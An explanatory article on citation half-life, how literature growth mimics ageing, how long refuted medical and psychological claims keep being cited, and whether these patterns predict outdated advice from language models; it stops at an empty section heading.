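# Citation half-life as a predictor of outdated advice from language models

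## What is a citation half-life, and why might it explain outdated advice from AI models?

Citation half-life is the median age of the works that a field's publications cite in a given year, and it measures how quickly the field's literature goes out of use. Librarians first used it to decide how long to keep journals and reports. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that people wrote over many decades, including much advice that experts have since dropped. If citation half-life shows how fast a field stops using its older writings, it may also help predict where a model's advice will be out of date.

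One example is the rule that people should change their passwords every month or every few months. By 2006 it had been around for about thirty years, according to *New Myths for Old* (2026), a blog post from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose guidelines many organisations treat as authoritative, recommended regular expiry in every version of its password guideline before 2017, according to *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions* (2024). The reasoning was that the chance of a password being stolen grows with time.

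In 2017 NIST reversed its advice and discouraged periodic password changes unless there was evidence of a compromise. People who expect to change a password soon tend to choose a weak one and then change it in a small, predictable way, such as raising a number by one. An attacker who has the old password can make the same change. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) went further and prohibited services that follow the standard from requiring periodic changes.

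The older advice stayed online. Murray and Malone (2020), in *Costs and benefits of authentication advice*, collected password advice from different organisations and found that much of it conflicted with other advice and with current research. *Make Them Change it Every Week!* (2023) reports several outdated or incorrect items in advice for software developers. The documents in that study included none of NIST's own special publications, although several cited NIST as an authority. Language models have also given outdated password guidance in answer to security questions. Perhaps a model trained years after 2017 still recommends what NIST has dropped because the text it learned from contains decades of the old advice and only a few years of the new.

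### A half-life for literature

A radioactive half-life is the time in which half the atoms in a sample decay. After two half-lives a quarter of the atoms remain, and the half-life of a given isotope never changes. Burton and Kebler (1960), in *The “half-life” of some scientific and technical literatures*, asked how far the analogy with radioactive decay holds for scientific writing. They hoped it would let librarians forecast how long a collection would stay in use.

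Burton and Kebler first defined the half-life much as physics does, as the time it takes for half of the literature published now to become obsolete. *A szakirodalom-avulás „felezési idő" mutatószámának a Burton-Kebler szerzőpároshoz való kötése* (Száva-Kováts, 2002), a Hungarian study of the term's origins, quotes the problems they saw with this definition. People would have to agree on what "obsolete" means, then wait thirty or forty years for a result. Also, a decayed atom turns into something else, whereas literature becomes "unused, but not unusable". Burton and Kebler therefore measured backwards, redefining the half-life as the time within which half of the currently active literature was published. In practice they took "active" to mean cited, so the half-life can be calculated immediately from a year's reference lists.

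For example, a paper might have ten references, aged 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 11, 18 and 40 years. The half-life of the list is the median age, 4.5 years, which is midway between the two middle ages, 4 and 5. The average age is higher, at 9.2 years, because of the 40-year-old reference. If that reference were 80 years old, the average would rise to 13.2 years, but the half-life would still be 4.5. The half-life of a field is the median age of all the references in its papers from one year.

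A related measure, the Price Index, is the percentage of references to works no more than five years old. In the example, six of the ten references qualify, so the Price Index is 60. Larivière, Archambault and Gingras (2007) explain in *Long-term variations in the aging of scientific literature* that the historian of science Derek de Solla Price meant the index to separate fast-growing fields with intense current research from the others.

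Burton and Green did a similar calculation on real data in *Technical Reports in Physics Literature* (1961). They found 335 references to technical reports in six months of two American physics journals and added up the percentages by year, starting with the newest reports. Reports from 1958 and 1959 made up 20 percent of the references. Including 1957 brought the total to 41 percent, and including 1956 brought it to 56 percent, so the midpoint fell among the 1956 reports. The method from Burton's earlier paper gave a median age of 2.4 years, compared with 4.6 years for physics literature as a whole.

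Burton and Kebler granted their analogy only "some validity" and thought the name perhaps unfortunate, since a subject's half-life, unlike an isotope's, can change as the subject changes. *Unfounded attribution of the “half-life” index-number of literature obsolescence* (Száva-Kováts, 2002) documents that they did not invent the term. Charles Gosnell had used it in 1944 for the books in a college library: if the stock of useful titles thins out by 5 percent a year, half of those still in use will be about fourteen years old or less. In 1958 the physicist J. D. Bernal gave half-lives of about two years for physics and fifteen for biology.

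Burton later disowned the term in a footnote to the 1961 article with Green, which recommends "median age" instead. Száva-Kováts counted 118 indexed citations of the 1960 article up to 2000 but only eight of the 1961 article, and none of those eight adopted the new name. The older term is still the usual one.

Early estimates of the half-life for physics were rough. Bernal's was two years and Burton and Green's was 4.6, though they were published within three years of each other. Line (1970) warned in *The ‘Half-Life’ of Periodical Literature* that many published half-lives hold only for the sample behind them and cannot reliably distinguish one subject from another. Larger databases have since made the measurements steadier. Larivière and colleagues found that medians rose from about 4.5 years in 1955 to more than 7 years in the natural sciences and engineering and 5.5 years in medicine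 in 2004. The slower growth of the literature accounts for at least part of the rise.

The similarly named "cited half-life" of a journal is calculated from the citations the journal receives, not from the references in its articles. Davis and Cochran (2015) found a mean cited half-life of 6.5 years across 13,455 journals, which should not be compared directly with the figures above.

### The research front

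Reference lists do not show the single smooth decline that a single half-life suggests. In *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, Price (1965) argued that they reflect two processes. In one, authors cite the whole archive of past science more or less at random, at a rate of about one citation per paper per year. In the other, they strongly prefer recent papers, and the half-life is only two or three years. Price called this small set of recent papers the research front.

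The evidence came from an index of the references in papers published in 1961. About 70 percent of the references were consistent with an even spread over everything ever published, and the other 30 percent were concentrated among the newest papers. After allowing for differences in how papers cite, Price made a rough guess that about half of all references go to the research front and half to the archive. Price also mapped all 200 papers on N-rays, a supposed form of radiation from the early 1900s that turned out not to exist. Again, half the references went to recent papers, and the rest were scattered over earlier ones.

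Burton and Kebler had already suspected that "classic" and "ephemeral" literature have separate half-lives. Fields cite the two in different proportions, with mathematics, geology and botany citing relatively more classic literature than physics and several branches of engineering do.

This makes it risky to infer the amount of old material from a half-life alone. Some arithmetic with Price's numbers gives an idea of the size of the problem, though Price did not do this calculation. Suppose that half the references have a half-life of 2.5 years, and that the other half spread evenly over an archive that doubles every 13.5 years, the rate in the 1961 data. Half of such an archive is always younger than 13.5 years, so the share of references older than *t* years is

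½ · 2^(−*t*/2.5) + ½ · 2^(−*t*/13.5).

Half of the citations are to works more than about 5.2 years old, so the citation half-life is about 5.2 years. Works more than twenty years old receive 18 percent of the citations, compared with the 7 percent they would receive under a simple exponential decline with the same half-life. Two fields can therefore have the same half-life even though one relies more than twice as heavily as the other on works over twenty years old.

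### How a model learns from text

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The first stage of building one is pretraining, which uses a body of text called the pretraining corpus that runs to trillions of words for a large model. The corpus includes books, scientific papers and computer code, but much of it comes from web crawls, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves a copy of each. The program saves whatever is online that day, so a 2025 crawl can include both NIST's newest guideline and a company's password policy from 2005 that nobody took down.

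In pretraining, the model takes the beginning of a passage and computes probabilities for the next word. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal settings to make the actual next word slightly more probable. This procedure repeats an enormous number of times without needing any check on whether a sentence is true or still current.

Suppose that 70 of every 100 passages on password expiry recommend regular changes and 30 advise against them, and that nothing else in the passages tells the two groups apart. The penalty in training is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual text. If the model gives the old advice probability *q*, its average penalty is

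−0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*),

which is smallest at *q* = 0.7. The best the model can do is to reproduce the proportions of the corpus. In practice the context often helps. A passage that mentions a 2024 audit, say, is more likely to continue with the newer advice, and a model can learn this.

Developers then turn the text predictor into an assistant by training it on sample conversations and reinforcing the answers that human raters or automatic graders prefer. This can teach the model to give the current recommendation even when the older one is far more common in the corpus. Many chatbots can also search the web before they answer. The proportions in the corpus are therefore a starting point for the model's advice, and experiments are needed to measure how much they still affect it after these later stages.

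### Old, superseded and refuted

"Outdated" can mean old, superseded or refuted. Being old is not a fault in itself. The 1960 definition of the half-life, for example, still works. A practice is superseded if the relevant experts once endorsed it but have since replaced or withdrawn it. A claim is refuted if later and stronger evidence contradicts it.

Advice on peanuts went through all of these stages. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended that high-risk infants, those with a food allergy in the immediate family, eat no peanuts until age three. The evidence was indirect, and *Recent advances in understanding and preventing peanut and tree nut hypersensitivity* notes that some of it relied on what parents remembered feeding their children. In 2008 the academy reported finding no convincing evidence for the delay but offered no new guidance, according to *Assessment of Pediatrician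 Awareness and Implementation of the Addendum Guidelines*. The advice had lost its official support, but no trial had yet shown it to be wrong.

That trial came in 2015. The researchers randomly assigned infants aged 4 to 11 months with severe eczema, egg allergy or both to eat peanut regularly or avoid it until age five. *Timing of Food Introduction and the Risk of Food Allergy* reports that, among children whose skin test was negative at the start, 13.7 percent of those who avoided peanut had become allergic by age five, compared with 1.9 percent of those who ate it. The trial refuted the advice to avoid peanut, which had already been superseded, and new US guidelines followed in 2017.

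The position a page takes affects a language model more than the page's date does. A parenting page from 2001 that advises avoidance and a page posted last week with the same advice push the model in the same direction. The relevant measure is the old share, which is the fraction of all text on a question in a corpus that still states the superseded claim. Pages that describe the old advice in order to reject it do not count toward this share.

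### The hypothesis

The idea that citation half-life might explain outdated advice is a chain of three links:

1. Literature ages at different speeds in different fields, and the citation half-life of a field measures that speed.
2. The speed of ageing shapes the mix of claims in a training corpus, so that half-life predicts the old share.
3. The larger the old share, the more often a model recommends the superseded practice.

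Each of these links is open to doubt. The first relies on citation counts, which assume, as Burton and Green acknowledged, that authors used what they cited and cited everything significant that they used. Authors also cite work to criticise it, and a half-life depends on how fast a literature grows as well as how fast it ages. The second link applies evidence from journals to the web, where most password policies cite no sources and even refuted claims can circulate for years. The third depends on how far later training overrides the corpus.

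Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. A short half-life could mean that researchers in a field drop old claims quickly, which would leave little superseded text behind, or that they revise their claims often, which would leave more of the written record out of date at any given time. Published research covers parts of the chain, but no study appears to have followed one set of practices through all three links. Each link therefore needs its own test, in the order above, starting with whether a citation half-life measures ageing at all.

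## Does a citation half-life measure ageing or only growth?

A citation half-life measures both ageing and growth. Half of a field's references may go to papers less than five years old because older papers are no longer much use, or because the field has published so much recently that authors have more new papers to choose from. In 1970, Line distinguished apparent ageing, the observed fall in citations as papers get older, from real ageing, which is what remains after allowing for the growth of the literature. A short half-life could therefore indicate that experts are changing their minds only to the extent that it reflects real ageing.

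### Looking back and following forward

A citation half-life uses the references from papers published in a single year. Line and Sandison (1974), in *‘Obsolescence’ and changes in the use of literature with time*, call this kind of measure synchronous. A diachronous study instead takes one paper, or one batch of papers, and counts the citations it receives in each later year. Line and Sandison also complain that writers on obsolescence rarely define it.

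Most studies are synchronous because these are easier to do. Each reference carries its own date, whereas a diachronous study needs an index that links citations to the papers they cite. Egghe and Rousseau (2000) point out in *Aging, obsolescence, impact, growth and utilization* that a diachronous study of a new paper also requires a long wait.

### How growth imitates ageing

If a field doubles every 15 years and had 1,000 papers in 2010, it has 2,000 in 2025. An author who chose references at random in 2025 would take half of them from the 1,000 papers published after 2010, so the median age of the references would be 15 years. In general, random draws from a literature that doubles every *D* years have a median age of *D* years.

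If the literature grew exponentially and a paper from 1980 had the same chance of being cited as one from last year, citations would still decline exponentially with the age of the cited paper. Newer literature would get more use "simply because there is more of it", as Line put it (quoted in Traag, 2022, *Citation models and research evaluation*).

Ghaffari and Wilson (2023), in *A model for reference list length of scholarly articles*, trace the confusion to a mistake about conditional probability. Reference lists show how likely a cited paper is to be old, whereas ageing concerns how likely an old paper is to be cited. The first probability can be small just because there are few old papers.

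### The growth correction

If growth and real ageing are both exponential, it is easy to separate them. Suppose a field publishes *N* papers this year and its output doubles every *D* years. Then *a* years ago it published *N* · 2^(−*a*/*D*) papers. Suppose also that the chance of a new paper citing any particular older one halves with every *r* years of age, so that it equals *c* · 2^(−*a*/*r*) for some constant *c*. The expected number of references to papers of age *a* in a new paper is the product of the two:

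*cN* · 2^(−*a*(1/*D* + 1/*r*)).

This is another exponential decline, and its half-life *h* is the one that a synchronous study observes:

1/*h* = 1/*D* + 1/*r*.

For example, if the observed half-life is 5 years and the literature doubles every 15 years, then the real half-life *r* is given by 1/*r* = 1/5 − 1/15 = 2/15, so *r* is 7.5 years. Growth accounts for a third of the apparent rate of ageing.

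Line's own correction gives the same answer, although it uses yearly factors instead of half-lives. Traag gives an example in which the literature grows by 5 percent a year and the median reference is 7 years old. The number of references is then multiplied by 0.906 for each extra year of age. Multiplying this factor by 1.05 to undo the growth gives 0.951, which corresponds to a half-life of 13.8 years. The formula above also gives 13.8, since 5 percent growth means doubling every 14.2 years. A librarian using the uncorrected figure might discard journals after 7 years even though readers would go on using them for almost 14.

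If *h* equals *D*, there is no real ageing, and if *h* is greater than *D*, the corrected half-life is negative. In an example from Egghe and Rousseau, Line's formula gives −9.2 years, which means that a paper's chance of being cited doubles with every 9.2 years of age, although they treat the result as invalid.

### Brookes and Sandison

Brookes (1970), in *The growth, utility, and obsolescence of scientific periodical literature*, called Line's technique "questionable and impractical", partly because of sampling error. A small error in the measured half-life can greatly change the corrected value. If the literature doubles every 15 years, mistaking a half-life of 5 years for 6 raises the corrected value from 7.5 years to 10, and mistaking 12 for 13 raises it from 60 years to 97.5.

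Brookes also wanted to allow for growth in the number of contributors. According to *Obsolescence factor*, a teaching text from INFLIBNET, India's university library network, Brookes argued that the rate of obsolescence stays constant if the literature and its contributors grow equally fast.

The diachronous half-life depends on how many authors could cite a paper. In the field where *D* is 15 and *r* is 7.5, that number grows each year, but the authors also have more papers to choose from. If reference lists stay the same length, these effects cancel and a paper's yearly citations halve every 7.5 years. If the lists lengthen as fast as the literature grows, the yearly citations halve only every 15 years. The synchronous half-life is 5 years in both cases, so one literature can have a half-life of 5, 7.5 or 15 years, depending on the method and whether its reference lists lengthen.

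Egghe (1993), in *On the influence of growth on obsolescence*, proved that faster growth increases obsolescence in a synchronous study and decreases it in a diachronous one. Reference lists have lengthened a great deal. Yin and Wang (2017), in *The Time Dimension of Science*, found that papers from 1970 received 7.87 percent more citations in 2013 than in 2006.

Alexander Sandison thought that a correction for growth was essential. In *The use of older literature and its obsolescence*, Sandison (1971) argued that the half-life fails a simple test of suitability without this correction, and that Brookes's own measures fail it too. He preferred to count uses per item. In *Thematic analysis and "obsolescence"*, Sandison (1983) wrote that ten uses of one book are not equivalent to ten uses of a hundred books, and that most studies had not even considered whether their age groups were the same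 size.

*Densities of Use, and Absence of Obsolescence, in Physics Journals at MIT* (Sandison, 1974) examined use per metre of shelf for 138 journals in the institute's science library. Use of the volumes from 1955 to 1968 showed no sign of falling with age, and there was some evidence that older volumes were used more. This is surprising because physics has a reputation for moving quickly. However, the study covers one library and only fourteen years of volumes, so it could easily miss a slow decline.

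Line (1974), in *Does physics literature obsolesce?*, accepted that growth is difficult to allow for with any precision and recommended diachronous studies as much more reliable. Griffith, Servi and colleagues (1979), in *The aging of scientific literature*, found that citation data fit Brookes's exponential model well, but that journals differ widely. Journals that readers use as an archive age slowly, while those that support a research front age quickly. Some journals aged at about the rate at which the literature grows. If that ageing rate was not corrected for growth, those journals did not really age.

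Much larger datasets have since settled part of the dispute. Yin and Wang counted the references in 2013 papers to papers from each earlier year, then divided each count by the number of papers published that year. This is Sandison's use per item, applied to the whole Web of Science, a large citation index. The result follows a lognormal curve, which rises to an early peak and then falls, quickly at first and more slowly later. If papers did not age, the curve would be flat.

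So ageing is real, but Sandison was right to doubt that it is exponential. Yin and Wang counted seventeen earlier studies that fitted a curve to the ages of references, of which twelve favoured an exponential or a variant of one. They explain this by the exponential growth of the literature, which dominates the curve at great ages. The *r* in the formula is a convenient summary, since the true rate of ageing changes as a paper gets older. *Unraveling the dynamics of growth, aging and inflation for citations* (2017) separates ageing from growth and from the lengthening of reference lists, and its results suggest that the remaining ageing is specific to each research field.

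### A century of reference lists

If growth shortens half-lives, half-lives should lengthen when growth slows. Larivière and colleagues tested this with references from 1900 to 2004, in a journal set that expanded from 77 titles to 3,718. The median age of the references was stable from about 1955 to 1970, then began to rise. In the natural sciences and engineering, the share of references to papers 21 to 50 years old more than doubled after the early 1970s.

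The two world wars provided a natural experiment. Scientists published fewer papers during each war, and the references in those papers were older because authors had less new work to cite. There is no reason to think the older papers had become more valuable.

Larivière and colleagues also compared the average age of cited papers with the average age of all papers in existence since 1900. The average age of all papers rose until 1945, fell until the mid-1970s as output surged, and then rose again. The age of cited papers followed roughly the same pattern, as if authors had chosen references at random from everything available, with no strong bias towards recent work.

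Random draws explain the direction of these changes much better than the medians. At Price's doubling time of 13.5 years, random draws would have a median age of 13.5 years, three times the 4.5 years observed in 1955. Putting the doubling time and the observed median into the formula gives a real half-life of 6.75 years.

This also limits how much slower growth can explain. If growth stopped completely, the observed half-life would rise only to 6.75 years. The 2004 median for medicine, 5.5 years, is below that limit, but the median for the natural sciences and engineering, more than 7 years, is above it, which suggests that papers in those fields also began to hold their value for longer. This conclusion is sensitive to the assumed doubling time. A doubling time of 10 years would raise the limit to 8.2 years, and slower growth could then account for the whole rise.

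Ghaffari and Wilson built a model with no ageing, in which a new paper cites every existing paper with the same probability. For papers from 2016, counting only references to work from 2006 onwards, the model predicted a median reference age of 5 years in chemistry, mathematics, economics and oncology. The median was exactly 5 in samples of thirty papers from each field. This is a weak test, because no reference in the sample could be more than about ten years old, and a slow start followed by a decline can produce the same median as no ageing. The average age was lower than predicted in three of the four fields, which is what ageing would produce. The model also implies that reference lists grew exponentially while the literature was growing exponentially, which Ghaffari and Wilson acknowledge is clearly false for most of the twentieth century.

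A comparison within a single field also casts doubt on whether growth fully explains half-life. *Quantifying the Online Long-Term Interest in Research* (2022) describes Gupta's 1998 study of theoretical population genetics, which found that the literature's growth rate and half-life may be unrelated. That could happen if real ageing varied enough to hide the effect of growth.

New technology can also change half-lives. In 1991, physicists and astronomers began sharing papers on the arXiv preprint server before publication. Larivière and colleagues found that the age of references in astronomy, which had been rising, began to fall that year, and that the same happened in nuclear and particle physics in the mid-1990s. The likely cause was faster access to new papers. In the formula, this would appear as faster real ageing, although the older results had not become outdated any faster.

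Online access may have helped older papers gain a larger share of citations. *On the Shoulders of Giants* (Verstak, Acharya and colleagues, 2014) found that in most fields the share going to older articles grew faster once large numbers of articles were online and searchable in full. But Larivière and colleagues had already found that the increase in references to papers 11 to 20 years old began around 1960, long before the web.

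Later measurements mostly show the same upward trend. Davis and Cochran found that the cited half-life of journals, which is based on citations received, rose by 0.13 years annually from 1997 to 2013. It increased in 209 of 229 subject categories, though it fell in engineering and chemistry journals. *Publication Boost in Web of Science Journals* (Šubelj and Fiala, 2017) examined about 1.8 million papers in physics and half a million in computer science. In computer science, the pattern of citations that papers receive over time had changed considerably, but correcting for the growing number of papers nearly eliminated the change.

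*The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (Larrègue and Gingras, 2026) has the longest recent series on the age of references. It responds to a claim that American scientists had started citing older work because the United States ended mandatory retirement for academics in 1994. In Web of Science data up to 2024, the average age of references rose steadily in both the United States and Britain, starting well before 1994. The average for 1995 to 2024 was 10 years in the United States and 9.9 in Britain. These are averages, so they are higher than the medians would be.

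Fields still differ a great deal. Dorta-González and Gómez-Déniz (2022), in *Modeling the obsolescence of research literature in disciplinary journals*, collected 872,442 references from 2019 papers in eighty highly cited journals. Their results for five of the eight subjects were:

| Subject | Median age of references (years) | References over twenty years old |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical and electronic engineering | 5 | 8% |
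| General chemistry | 5 | 11% |
| General medicine | 6 | 9% |
| General physics and astronomy | 9 | 25% |
| History | 13 | 41% |

None of these figures corrects for growth. If the engineering literature doubled every 10 years and the chemistry literature every 30, the same median of 5 years would mean a real half-life of 10 years in engineering and 6 in chemistry. These doubling times are invented, but they show that ranking fields by half-life may differ from ranking them by how fast they really age.

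### Whether a claim still holds

Even a half-life perfectly corrected for growth measures how much authors use older papers, not whether those papers are right. Traag lists several reasons why citations to a paper may decline. Its result may have become common knowledge, as with the Nash equilibrium in game theory, which authors often mention without citing John Nash. Newer work may have replaced it, the field may have lost interest in the question, or the paper may have been wrong. A half-life combines all of these declines, even though advice based on a result that has become common knowledge is very unlikely to be outdated.

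Newer accounts can also be less accurate than older ones. Sandison's 1983 letter gives the example of contracting muscle fibres, which biologists described correctly in the 1890s and textbooks described wrongly in the 1930s and 1940s. The later authors distrusted discoveries made with a microscope.

A half-life is also too broad to detect most changes in advice. It summarises everything a field cites, so NIST's reversal on password expiry would hardly affect the median for computer security, which depends on thousands of papers about other things. At most, a corrected half-life indicates how quickly researchers in a field turn to newer work.

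The growth that Line wanted to remove may be more useful for predicting what a language model is trained on. When experts in a fast-growing field change their minds, pages giving the new view soon outnumber those giving the old one, even if nobody deletes the old pages.

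## How long do refuted claims stay in circulation?

Authors repeat refuted claims for years, sometimes for well over a decade. Evidence from medicine and psychology suggests that it takes roughly 5 to 15 years before half of the new papers that would have supported a refuted claim no longer do. Citation half-life is easy to confuse with this delay and with how long findings remain true, which has a half-life of about 45 years in research on liver disease.

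What a language model learns depends on both how quickly findings are refuted and how quickly authors accept the change. A field whose findings are refuted quickly has to change its advice often, and authors who are slow to accept the change keep publishing the old advice.

### The half-life of knowledge

The economist Fritz Machlup usually gets credit for the phrase "half-life of knowledge", from a 1962 book on how the United States produces and distributes knowledge. This is the time until half of what a field knows has turned out to be wrong or been replaced. By one estimate, the half-life of an engineering degree fell from 35 years in 1930 to about 10 in 1960. Experts polled on professional psychology gave estimates from 3.3 to 19 years, depending on the specialty.

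Such figures are hard to check. A real measurement would require listing everything a field knew in some year and testing each item again later, but there is no agreed way to divide knowledge into items or to separate it from opinion.

Poynard, Munteanu and colleagues (2002), in *Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, collected 474 conclusions about cirrhosis and hepatitis in adults from articles published between 1945 and 1999. A panel of experts rated each conclusion as still true, true but obsolete, or false, as Clough explains in *Keeping up with medical ‘truth’*. In 2000, 60 percent were still true, 19 percent were obsolete and 21 percent were false. The researchers plotted the survival of the conclusions as they would plot that of patients, and found a half-life of 45 years.

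The rate of decay varied. About 86 percent of the conclusions from individual studies survived for 20 years, while Clough gives an average of only 26 percent for 50 years. A constant half-life of 45 years would leave 73 percent after 20 years and 46 percent after 50. The 26 percent figure is less certain, because only articles from 1945 to 1950 were old enough to contribute to it.

Poynard and colleagues found that conclusions from better studies did not last longer, contrary to their expectation. Conclusions from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, fared worst, with 57 percent still held to be true after 20 years. Whether a randomised trial's conclusion was positive or negative mattered more. After 50 years, 68 percent of negative conclusions were still held to be true, compared with 14 percent of positive ones. This is a problem for medical advice, because a recommendation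 to use a treatment normally relies on a positive conclusion.

Shojania and colleagues (2007) found much shorter survival times for systematic reviews, which gather all the trials on a question. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date*, they followed 100 reviews of drugs, devices and procedures published between 1995 and 2005, looking for new evidence important enough to justify an update. The median review lasted 5.5 years, and 23 percent needed updating within two years.

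The 45-year and 5.5-year figures differ largely because the two studies counted different things as failure. A review can need an update because a treatment works less well than it seemed to, even if the treatment is still worth using. The panel on liver disease would probably have rated that review's conclusion as true.

The median age of references in medicine in 2004 was, by coincidence, also 5.5 years. But if liver research is at all typical, authors stop citing most medical papers decades before the conclusions fail.

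Survival figures also depend on whether anyone has tried to refute a claim. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* reports that only 24 of 89 prominent clinical findings had a later study suitable for confirming or contradicting them. The other 65 may be correct, or they may have survived because nobody checked them.

### Medical reversals

A medical reversal occurs when a randomised trial shows that an established practice is no better than an older or simpler one. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) covers trials published in *JAMA* and the *Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017. Of the 3,017 trials that tested a medical practice, 396 (13 percent) were reversals.

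National guidelines recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots after a stroke. In a 2009 trial of about 2,500 patients, 10 percent of those who wore the stockings developed a clot in a deep vein, compared with 10.5 percent of those who did not. The stockings also caused harm, with adverse events in 5 percent of the patients who wore them and 1 percent of the others.

The figure of 13 percent understates how often established practices failed, because 1,373 of the trials tested new treatments. Of the other 1,644 trials, 396 were reversals, or 24 percent. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* reports a lower rate for cancer, with 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices published in leading oncology journals, or 13 percent.

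These results don't show that a quarter of medical practice is useless, because researchers have more reason to test a practice they already doubt, and leading journals may prefer surprising results. Systematic reviews confirmed only 53 percent of the 396 reversals, and the rest were either inconclusive or had no review. Herrera-Perez and colleagues did not measure how long each practice had been in use, but they note that doctors are slow to give up an established practice after a trial has contradicted it.

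### Vitamin E after the trials

In 1993 two large observational studies reported about 40 percent fewer cardiovascular events among people who took vitamin E. Such studies compare people who chose a supplement with people who did not, so other differences between the groups can produce a misleading result. In January 2000 a large randomised trial called HOPE found no benefit. By late 2004 a meta-analysis had linked high doses to a slightly higher risk of death.

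In *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature*, Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis (2007) sampled papers published before and after the HOPE trial that cited either of the 1993 studies. Two readers independently judged whether each paper favoured vitamin E for preventing cardiovascular disease.

| Year of citing paper | Favourable | Equivocal | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 77% | 21% | 2% |
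| 2001 | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| 2005 | 50% | 16% | 34% |

Five years after HOPE, half of the papers still supported the claim, and many of these omitted the contrary evidence. In 2001 and 2005 combined, 50 of the 68 papers that did not cite HOPE were favourable, compared with 10 of the 44 that did. Favourable papers were also much more common in specialist journals than in general medical ones. Some authors defended vitamin E by arguing that the trials had used a synthetic form or treated patients whose disease was too advanced.

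Tatsioni and colleagues acknowledge that papers citing the original studies are likely to include a disproportionate number of defenders, so they also sampled 29 papers from 2005 that cited HOPE. Only 21 percent favoured vitamin E, but fewer than half were clearly against it.

An influential 1981 review suggested that beta-carotene could prevent cancer, but large trials contradicted this between 1994 and 1996. A decade later, in 2006, 10 of the 16 papers in the sample that cited the review were still favourable to the claim. By then authors had mostly stopped disputing the contrary evidence, and none of the ten favourable papers mentioned the main trial.

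### When a finding fails to replicate

Psychology offers a larger set of cases, because researchers there have systematically repeated earlier experiments. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) covers 80 papers from three such projects in psychology, economics and general science. Papers that failed to replicate were cited about 16 more times per year than those that succeeded, and the gap did not close after the failures became public. Only 12 percent of later citations to the failed papers acknowledged the failure.

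The result drew wide attention, partly because a press release said that such papers are cited "153 times more". The statistician Andrew Gelman pointed out in a blog post, *nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), that 153 is the average number of extra citations, not a multiple. He also agreed with a correspondent, Carol Ting, that a single statistically nonsignificant replication does not make the original finding false. A reader of the post suggested that replicators might pick papers that are both famous and doubtful, which would create a link between citations and failure to replicate. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had tried to avoid this problem by using projects with objective selection rules.

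Other early studies also found little correction. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* examined 95 replications in psychology and found little evidence that citations had adjusted. *Is Economics Self-Correcting*, by Ankel-Peters and Fiala, found that critical comments in the *American Economic Review* did not affect citations to the original papers, even when the problems were substantial. Their survey showed that the critics and the original authors often disagreed about whether the contribution still stood.

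Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, had more failures and more years of data. They compared citations of 228 papers after each failed to replicate with the trend before. Citations fell by an average of 14 percent, and the drop grew every year. This is the best evidence that replication failures reduce citations, although growing scepticism about older methods could have contributed. Some of the remaining citations are critical, so supportive citations probably fell by more than 14 percent.

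In *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021) examined what authors claimed in 604 papers citing psychology studies that much larger replications had contradicted. One of the original studies had reported that people find cartoons funnier when holding a pen in a way that makes them smile. After the replication, the share of its citations that were favourable fell from 88 to 78 percent. For a study claiming that self-control runs down with use, the share fell only from 79 to 77 percent. Most papers citing either study did not mention the replication.

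### How unsupported claims spread

A claim can gain support in print without any new evidence. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) mapped 242 papers and 675 citations to trace the belief that beta-amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, damages muscle in patients with inclusion body myositis. Four papers with supporting data received 94 percent of the citations to the experimental evidence, and six papers whose data weakened or contradicted the belief received the other 6 percent.

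The claim spread largely through review articles. They added no data of their own, but 95 percent of the chains of supporting citations passed through just four of them, all from one research group. Some authors also cited hypotheses as facts. One paper proposed that amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it as showing that they do. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while critical citations reached only 21.

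This shows why the amount of text behind a claim can be a poor guide to the evidence for it, but it doesn't directly measure how long refuted claims last, because the belief was disputed rather than refuted. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* used similar methods on two popular statistics about farming and water, one of them across a network of 2,926 documents.

Even a retraction often goes unnoticed. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) examined 13,252 passages in biomedical papers that cited work after it was retracted, and found that only 5.4 percent acknowledged the retraction. *Post retraction citations in context* (Bar-Ilan and Halevi, 2017) looked at 238 documents citing retracted articles and found that the vast majority cited them positively.

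Recent studies disagree about how much retraction reduces citations. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* reports that 30 percent of the retracted articles that had been cited received more citations after retraction than before. *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* reports that 47 percent of citations of the retracted articles came at least a year after retraction. But *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology* found that the median number of citations fell from 4 before retraction to 1 afterwards. These comparisons depend on how long each paper was available before and after its retraction. They also include papers withdrawn for misconduct, whose claims may still be true.

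### Citing a paper to reject it

In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper in the *Lancet* suggesting that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine was linked to autism. The journal retracted part of it in 2004 and all of it in 2010. The claims were fraudulent, and the paper became notorious.

The retracted article by Wakefield et al. remained heavily cited. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* covers 1,153 works that cited it, most of them negatively. An average of 54 works cited it each year from 2005 to 2010, and 63 from 2011 to 2018. Between those periods, the share that noted a retraction rose from 38 to 72 percent, so the number that didn't note one fell from about 33 a year to 18.

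Authors were increasingly citing the paper to warn against its claim, so the rise in citations did not mean that support was growing. With beta-carotene, by contrast, few papers still cited the 1981 review in 2006, but most of those that did still supported its claim. To measure how much of a corpus still supports a refuted claim, someone has to read each passage.

### Estimating the adoption half-life

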